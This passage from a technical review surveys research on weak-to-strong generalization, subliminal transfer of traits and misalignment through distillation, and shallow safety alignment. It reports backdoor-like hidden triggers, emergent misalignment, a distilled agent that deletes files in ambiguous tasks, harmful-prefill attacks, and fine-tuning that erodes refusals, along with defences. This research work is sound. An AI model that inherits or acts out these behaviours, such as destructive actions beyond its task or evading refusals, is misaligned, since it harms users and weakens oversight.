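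1. Train a small model on correct labels. It becomes the weak teacher and labels new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. Train a large model, the student, on these labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done.

They measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{large model with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

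If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that does as well as its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

The tasks were chess puzzles, predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues explain that a large model may already be able to do the task after pretraining, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, the task most closely related to how developers align chatbots.

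The student may learn to predict the teacher's mistakes too, since training rewards it for matching the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues reduced this with an additional loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Suppose the teacher's label is "no" and the student leans toward "yes". Ordinary training pulls the student's probability of "yes" toward 0. If both losses have equal weight, they pull it toward 0.5 instead, so the student keeps more of its own view. With the additional loss, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks. However, this loss also preserves the student's own mistakes, and none of the methods they tried worked consistently across all settings.

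They also give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than supervising GPT-4 was in their experiment. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data included good human answers to tasks like these, but no human text would demonstrate superhuman performance.

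### Disagreement and improvement

A student that beats its teacher has to disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions, the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement. Write E(f, g) for the average squared difference between the predictions of f and g. Then

$$E(\text{student},\text{truth})\ \le\ E(\text{teacher},\text{truth})-E(\text{student},\text{teacher})$$

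The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The teacher, the student and the truth are treated as three points, with E as the squared distance between any two of them. Training moves the student to the point closest to the teacher within the region the student can reach. If the truth also lies in this region, and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then the angle at the student's point must be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly toward the truth. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

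For example, a teacher estimates the weights of packages, half of them blue and half red. Every package weighs 10 kg, but the teacher estimates 9 kg for blue ones and 13 kg for red ones, so its average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student's input does not include color, and it has to give the same estimate for every package. The best fit to the teacher's labels is their average, 11 kg. The student's average squared disagreement with the teacher is then 4, and its own squared error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement (5 − 4). The student has lost the teacher's color-dependent error but kept its average overestimate of 1 kg.

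| Situation | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packages weigh 10 kg, student cannot see color | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| All packages weigh 10 kg, student can see color | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue packages weigh 9 kg and red ones 13 kg, student cannot see color | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, the student can represent the teacher's mistake, so it copies the labels perfectly and does no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues see this danger in models that are good at predicting people. In the last row, the teacher is right and the student cannot represent the truth, which violates a condition of the theorem. The disagreement is 4, as in the first row, but here it measures how much worse the student is than the teacher. Somebody who doesn't know the true weights cannot tell the first row from the last by the disagreement alone.

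The theorem also assumes squared error and unlimited labels. Its convexity condition holds if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but usually not if it adjusts the whole network. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version for students that can only approximate the truth and have a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms, some of which shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, again for convex sets of students.

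Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) remove both the convexity condition and the requirement that the student be able to represent the truth in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their inequality concerns averages over many possible training runs and has an additional error term, which disappears if the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that might have produced that student. Such a student would not reproduce one teacher's random mistakes, because other teachers would have made different ones. In their experiments, students that learned from the combined predictions of several teachers had lower test losses than students with a single teacher. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the teachers share, such as a preference for flattering answers that every human rater has.

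### Labels for unfamiliar examples

In Burns and colleagues' design, the teacher labels examples like those it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested weak teachers on examples unlike their training data. They trained weak image classifiers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its teacher.

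The next experiments used more natural changes, such as new camera locations for wildlife photos. The weak teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a much stronger vision model.

| Images that the teacher labels | Teacher | Ordinary student | RAVEN student | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos like its training data | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
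| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Medical images, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

On familiar photos, the ordinary student recovered about 61% of the gap. On the three unfamiliar sets, it recovered an average of only 2%.

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. In the table it uses three, which differ only in their random seed. Such teachers vary much more in their accuracy on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The student first trains on examples that all the teachers label the same way. It then trains on all examples, with a weighted average of the teachers' predictions as its target, and training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights in that average.

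RAVEN is given no information about which teacher is best. It shifts weight toward the teachers whose predictions are closest to the student's, and these tend to be the more accurate ones if the first stage has given the student a reasonable start. In most runs, the most accurate teacher ended up with the highest weight. The method would presumably fail when the teachers agree on a wrong answer, because the student would learn that answer in the first stage and RAVEN would then give more weight to the teachers that predict it.

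RAVEN raised the average gap recovered on the unfamiliar images to 16%, compared with 10% from averaging three teachers. Jeon and colleagues report this difference as a 55% improvement, but it is about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the gap remains. PGR can also make small gains look large when the gap is small. On one set of medical exam questions, RAVEN raised accuracy from the teacher's 25.7% to 26.5%. This counts as recovering 43% of the gap because the same student reached only 27.6% with correct labels.

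### Judging harmlessness and helpfulness

In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained a weak model to judge which answers were more helpful, had it judge which were more harmless, and then trained a larger model on those judgments. GPT-4o compared both models' answers with reference answers. The larger model won 61.4% of comparisons after ordinary training, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% with correct labels. The weak model won 59.8%, so the larger model did better than its teacher despite the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness. But Jeon and colleagues list the same 59.8% for a weak model trained on harmlessness judgments, so this baseline may not reflect how much the shift hurt the teacher.

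In newer tests without such a shift, Xu and colleagues trained models to judge harmlessness or helpfulness from a smaller model's labels and compared several losses. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the student to match its teacher's confidence, so a label of 50.04% for "yes" carries almost no information. *Reverse cross-entropy* swaps the roles of label and prediction, so the loss is lowest when the student assigns "yes" a probability of 100%. Their combined loss uses the reverse version when the teacher's confidence is low and the ordinary version otherwise.

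With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the combined loss raised accuracy on helpfulness from 66.0% to 69.2% but made almost no difference on harmlessness (96.1% against 96.0%). With ordinary cross-entropy and the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student was more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one, by 2.4 percentage points on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. These models only judged answers that others had written, so the results do not show whether a larger student can learn to refuse from a small teacher.

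## How training on some states changes behavior on others

Training also changes a student's behavior in states it has not visited, because the student uses the same parameters in every state. This can bring the student closer to its teacher even on subjects absent from the training text.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only outputs that matched a strict format and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on them. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it chose owls much more often than the original model did. As a second baseline, they trained another copy on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The effect, which they call *subliminal learning*, also occurred with other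 animals, with trees, and with code or mathematical reasoning in place of numbers.

The effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher that preferred cats. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, a student of an ordinary teacher in 2.9%, and a student of the teacher that preferred cats in 91.1%.

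Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can transfer in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code solved math problems with written reasoning. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned. Students trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

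The simplest explanation, that the data contained hints about owls or bad intentions that the filters missed, does not fit the evidence well. Language models that Cloud and colleagues prompted to look for such hints could not reliably find them. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, although a different model should also have been able to learn from any hints about owls. The one pair of different models with clear transfer was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of parameters).

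### Learning digits from noise

A much smaller experiment shows the effect without using language. Cloud and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated it 100 times. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. Training the teacher to classify digits with the first ten also changes the other three, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

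The student started from the teacher's initial parameters and learned to reproduce the teacher's three spare outputs using only images of random noise. Its training included no digits, labels, or any of the teacher's ten outputs for digits. It still classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%, while guessing would give about 10%.

In a similar experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting parameters and 9.5% with different ones. Accuracy still reached 73.1% when training could change only the shared hidden layers, but stayed at 8.4% when it could change only the spare outputs.

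### Why one small step does not lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The proof is short if the loss is squared error.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters. The teacher takes one small step that reduces its own training loss L_T, so its parameters change by

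$$\Delta_T=-\eta_T\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

where η_T is the size of the step. Now give the student any input x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs for x respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs for x then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

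$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since Δ_T points in the direction that lowers L_T, the student's step also cannot raise L_T if the steps are small enough for these approximations to hold. This is true even if the input x is unrelated to L_T.

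For example, a model might have only two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its tendency to help with dangerous requests is *a*, and the length of its code comments is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher on dangerous requests raises *a* to 1, so its comment length also rises to 1. A student that starts from the same parameters is then trained to match only the teacher's comments. This training raises *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends with *a* = 0.5, half of the teacher's tendency to help with dangerous requests, even though it was never trained on any.

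If comment length depended only on *b*, the overlap would be zero. The teacher's comments would not have changed, and nothing would transfer. Transfer also depends on the shared start. A student that starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3 writes longer comments than the teacher, so training lowers both parameters by 1. Its willingness falls to −1, further from the teacher's than before.

### From one step to many

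The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, and it concerns the teacher's training loss as a whole. If the teacher learned several things at once, the student could move toward it on some and away from it on others. Real training also takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at the shared starting point.

At each training step in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that best matched the teacher's spare outputs with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The average cosine was only 0.0075, so the directions were almost unrelated, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the small overlap wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student learned the spare outputs just as fast. At least in this network, a tiny bias that persists through training is therefore enough to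 account for the whole effect.

Removing the overlap works as a test but is less useful as a defense, because Kitkana and Arora needed labeled digits to compute the overlap, and a developer would need to know which trait to look for. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which doesn't require that knowledge. It initially penalizes the student for departing from the original model, then relaxes the penalty. This lowered accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

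The amount of transfer depends heavily on the inputs, even though the theorem allows any. In the digit experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digits. With language models, the preference for cats reached 90.8% after training on random numbers, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions. The researchers suggest that unstructured inputs activate more of the network's features, which makes overlap with the trait more likely.

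### Different starting parameters

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer, but not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether it is necessary using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Some versions started from the same parameters but saw their training data in a different order, and others started from different parameters. The researchers trained each student on numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal, then measured how much more probability the student gave that animal than a matched control student did.

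| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude students that failed to beat every control, so the typical gain across all students with different starting parameters was even smaller. But far more students succeeded than chance would produce, and in one extreme case a student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language modeling.

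The pattern changed when students were trained by on-policy distillation on ordinary text, using the teacher's full list of probabilities. All students then gained relative to their controls, and those that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. A further test by Tang and colleagues suggests why. They restricted the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and then excluded animal names from it. Transfer fell sharply when teacher and student were the same model, and almost disappeared when Pythia-160M taught a larger Pythia model.

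When the teacher and student were different models, much of the on-policy effect probably came fairly directly from the student copying the teacher's probabilities. These were too high for animal words in all kinds of text. A developer who read the training text would not have noticed, because a word can get extra probability without appearing.

### Misaligned teachers and three ways of training

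In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that give harmful advice, rather than teachers with a harmless, easily measured animal preference. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as medical advice or critiques of sports plans. Such training often makes a model misaligned in other areas too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The student was another copy of the original aligned model.

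They trained students in three ways: imitating text the teacher had written, matching the teacher's full probability distribution at each token of that text, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL and a single score per token. For each method, they compared two sets of prompts, math problems and a broad collection of harmless requests on 29 topics. They used a separate model to count the students' answers that were coherent but misaligned.

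| Training method | Broad prompts | Math prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

*Misaligned answers by students based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.*

On-policy distillation with broad prompts closed 79% of the gap between the original model and the teachers. With math prompts it closed 23%, even though the math set had about six times as many examples. In a test with another model, removing misaligned answers from the student's own text before each update made no difference to the final result, so the teacher was not simply reinforcing harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote.

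The broad prompts were harmless, but they asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same four kinds of task that the researchers had used to create misaligned teachers. When a prompt asks for advice, a teacher's scores directly favor the wording of bad advice, and the later tests also asked for advice and critiques. I therefore think the 67.2% mostly reflects ordinary imitation that a text filter cannot catch. The 24.5%, still more than three times the original model's rate, is better evidence of an effect on unvisited states.

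Askin and colleagues also varied the teacher and the text separately. They used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. One model supplied the text, and either the same model or the other supplied the probabilities.

| Model that supplied the probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Misaligned in medical tutoring | Average of four tests |
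|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 16.4% |

How often students gave misaligned answers depended almost entirely on which model supplied the probabilities. When a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities along correct math solutions taken from the dataset itself, students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% in the same test when the teacher had also written the solutions. Checking who wrote the training text would therefore miss most of the risk.

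### Restoring alignment

The same process can also repair a model. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. With the broad prompts, all three methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level. An aligned teacher could also restore a student when the training text was the harmful data that had corrupted it. This is encouraging for on-policy distillation because it suggests that an aligned model can give useful guidance on harmful text it would not have written.

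Realignment was more complete than misalignment had been, since students of misaligned teachers never quite reached their teachers' misalignment rates. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made it easier to return to aligned behavior. The conditions were favorable, though, because the misaligned student was a recent copy of an aligned model and differed from it only by a short episode of bad training. A derived model with another origin, or one that never had safety training, would have much more to learn from an aligned teacher.

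### Harm avoidance learned from science questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a safety-related tendency can pass between model families through ordinary schoolwork. They used 22 short scenarios to train two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one to accept harm in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Their main test, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%.

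Both teachers then answered the same science and technology questions, and students trained only on the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. A second experiment used on-policy distillation on knowledge questions.

| Student | Text from harm-accepting teacher | Text from harm-avoiding teacher | Scores from harm-accepting teacher | Scores from harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
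| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

*How often students avoided harm on ManagerBench.*

Granite, an IBM model, shares no parameters with Qwen, so a shared initialization cannot explain these results. The differences were smaller with on-policy distillation, but the two experiments used different questions, so they don't show that the source of the text was responsible. Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, and their Granite students hardly differed from each other. Additional training on human preferences made the Qwen-taught students more harm-avoiding, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still differed from students of the original model.

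On two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, students of the harm-accepting teacher were not reliably more compliant than the other students. The two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so their students had almost no difference to inherit, and we can't conclude from this result that refusals don't transfer. The experiment does show that a student's refusal rate can look normal even when its choices as an agent have changed a lot.

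Even a single grade per answer may be enough to transfer a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that students trained by reinforcement learning acquired traits from the language model that judged their answers. It also found that removing only the differences between judges' rewards eliminated the transfer.

### An agent that learned to delete

An agent that inherits a habit from its teacher can do irreversible damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files, accounts and records. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

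The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder action such as archiving. It took the destructive option first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose destruction in 16.4% of trials, so part of the increase did not come from a habit of deleting. Dang and colleagues explain that the short training plans taught students to act at once instead of investigating. In a second environment, agents could look up information before acting, and their actions changed simulated files and accounts. The biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts there, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher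 had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. The biased student nearly always obeyed instructions that forbade destruction.

The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the student could have learned something about the missing tasks from the mix that remained. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the data for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their students still became more destructive.

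Dang and colleagues also tried a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this conditional behavior, but Dang and colleagues warn that the teacher had learned it less firmly. *Beyond Owls* (2026), by contrast, reports transfer of hidden triggers and of capabilities that the original model lacked.

### Divergence tokens

Removing parts of the data is the most direct way to find out which parts carry a trait. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the trait to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

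Tang and Yen applied the same method to their science answers. About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out reduced the difference in harm avoidance between the two groups of students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not noticeably reduce it. The remaining difference must come from other positions. The difference also persisted when another model rewrote all the answers, which suggests that natural text can carry a tendency in more ways than lists of numbers.

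In some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Training on these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

### Steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed a *steering vector* for cats, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal activations to change its behavior. They recorded the teacher's average activations with the instruction to love cats and subtracted its average activations without the instruction. Adding this vector to the original model had much the same effect as the instruction.

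Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost no preference. The strength of each animal's vector also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model did not transfer.

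This fits well with divergence tokens. A small push on the activations changes only the teacher's close choices, and a student can reproduce those choices by learning the same push. It also explains why training on numbers rarely passes a trait between different models, since the same push has different side effects in each. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for the parameter change most consistent across them. This identified animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and removing the change suppressed them with little effect on the tasks. However, the method always finds some consistent change, so a person still has to work out whether it represents an unwanted trait.

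The steering account is probably incomplete, because *Beyond Owls* found transfer that a steering vector could not reproduce. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires an adaptive optimizer, which scales each parameter's updates separately, and low-rank training, which restricts how the parameters can change. But Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M without either. The effect can also depend on superficial conditions, such as the model's standard instructions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when these differed between training and testing.

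### A Spanish style that did not transfer

One on-policy experiment had a very different outcome. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often its students answered in Spanish. Students trained with forward KL, or with reverse KL on the teacher's text, almost always answered in Spanish. Those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English.

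Piskorz and colleagues suspect that once the student has begun in English, even a teacher instructed to use Spanish predicts that the text will continue in English. If so, the two models' predictions differ mainly at the first word. Suppose the student starts in Spanish with probability 0.0001 and the teacher with probability 0.95. By the formulas given earlier, forward KL pushes the Spanish logit up by 0.95. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.0012, because it has little effect on tokens the student rarely writes.

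Harmful advice is different because it consists of English words that the student already uses. Askin and colleagues' original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and Tang and Yen's students often accepted harm before any distillation. In such cases, a teacher can shift probability between options that both have a real chance of appearing, at many points in an answer.

The measurements also differ in sensitivity. ManagerBench can detect a shift of a few percentage points, whereas a student has to overcome a strong preference for English before it writes anything in Spanish. Tang and colleagues saw a preference for bears transfer with reverse KL even though students rarely write about bears, perhaps because they measured the probability of the word directly. Different starting parameters are a less convincing explanation for the Spanish result, because harm avoidance passed from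 Qwen to Granite with the same kind of training.

A developer could test the first explanation by teaching the student to answer in Spanish 10% of the time before distillation begins. This would raise the push from reverse KL in the example above from 0.0012 to 0.46, and the style should transfer. By the same arithmetic, a student that has almost stopped refusing dangerous requests will get very little push from a teacher that always refuses.

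## Whether safety behavior survives distillation

Safety training may teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* with two families of open models, Llama-2 and Gemma. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this rate to 2.1%.

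Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers. To test for this, Qi and colleagues ran the base and safety-trained models over the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers from safety-trained models rose from almost zero to over 50%.

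They attribute this *shallow* alignment to training that rarely reaches states where a harmful answer has already begun. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, but once it has learned to refuse at the first word, its rollouts rarely contain a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, much as Pomerleau added shifted images. This often made models more robust to common attacks.

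### Later work on shallow refusals

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a second explanation, which applies even when the training data contains complete refusals. The later words of a refusal follow predictably from the earlier ones, so the model has little left to learn about them. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and, once that token is in place, gives the second 0.90. Ordinary training pushes a recorded token's logit up by one minus its probability, which is 0.98 for the first token and 0.10 for the second. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to training signals that are strong early in the answer and weak later.

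The model may still recognize harm late in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The model's activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless text far more clearly than its activations at the surrounding words.

Training can also change a model's behavior at later positions in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly the resulting model avoided each token of an unsafe answer. The average natural logarithm of the ratio of the untrained model's probability to the trained model's rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100. A typical unsafe token at these positions went from about 27 times less likely than in the untrained model to about 8,100 times less likely.

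*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models as shallowly aligned, citing Qi and colleagues. Its method has the model write a safety assessment and a decision before it answers. Training changed the model's predictions mainly during the assessment. After the decision, they nearly matched those of the model before this training. If the model wrongly decides to answer, there is presumably little to stop it from completing the answer.

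### A teacher that learned safety in pretraining

A student could easily learn shallow refusals from its teacher and then lose them in its next round of training. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for both on-policy and off-policy distillation in *Can Native Safety Travel?*

Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned about safety during pretraining. Its developers had scored web documents for risk, rewritten moderately unsafe ones as safe text, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's counterpart with ordinary pretraining. The main experiment went as follows:

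1. The student receives a prompt from the teacher's safety pretraining data and writes two responses of up to 256 tokens each.
2. The teacher scores every token, and training reduces the reverse KL between the two models over the student's 16 likeliest options.
3. The student also trains on ordinary chat and safety examples, to preserve its general abilities. This part of the loss has a weight of 0.3, and distillation has a weight of 0.7.
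4. Shang and colleagues measure the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the student complies, on four sets of requests.
5. They train the student for one pass through GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and measure the ASR again.

The math problems are harmless, and a customer might well train a model on something similar. Shang and colleagues compared this student with three others. One trained only on the chat and safety examples. Another used on-policy distillation from a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining. The third learned off-policy from text that SafeLM had written. All of them, and the teacher in the table below, trained on the same kind of chat and safety examples.

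| Model | ASR before math training | ASR after math training | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

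Before the math training, SafeLM's two students looked equally safe. Their reported percentages correspond to four and two harmful answers out of 320 requests on one test, and none on the other three tests. After the math training, the off-policy student complied with harmful requests three times as often as the on-policy one and slightly more often than the student that had skipped distillation.

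On-policy training alone was not enough, because the student of the ordinary safe teacher did no better. The successful student kept its general abilities, although SafeLM itself scored very poorly on the general tests.

### What changed inside the answers

To explain the difference, Shang and colleagues let the original student continue harmful prompts and found the positions where it wrote harmful words. They then checked how likely the trained models were to write those words there. The on-policy student had become much less likely to do so, with a drop almost as large as SafeLM's. The off-policy student had changed far less, and the chat and safety examples alone had made little difference.

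This fits the theory well. SafeLM rarely writes the first half of a harmful answer, so the off-policy student, which trains on SafeLM's text, gets little training on how to continue one. The on-policy student writes such openings itself, at least early in training, and SafeLM's scores then train it to avoid the next harmful word. But Shang and colleagues show only five words, and both SafeLM and the on-policy student strongly suppress all of them, so the comparison probably makes the on-policy student look better than a random selection of words would.

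In one example, a refusal became deeper during on-policy training. After 250 steps, the student responded to a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites by apologizing and then describing some anyway. After 500 steps, it refused without recommending any.

Shallow alignment would also explain why training on harmless math problems weakens safety so much. Training a model to solve every problem it receives may weaken its habit of opening with a refusal, and a student whose safety depends on that opening then has no other safeguard. The opening can change quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the first few tokens changed most. A direct test of this explanation would be to begin the responses of SafeLM's two students with harmful text, before any math training, and see which student recovers.

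The comparison is flawed because Shang and colleagues changed both the source of the text and the divergence. They trained the on-policy student with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues found that the choice of divergence can matter more than the source of the text. Shang and colleagues also report only one figure per condition, without the variation between repeated runs. The gap between 15.47% and 5.16% is large enough that it is probably real, but some of it may come from the divergence.

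### Larger students and harmful training data

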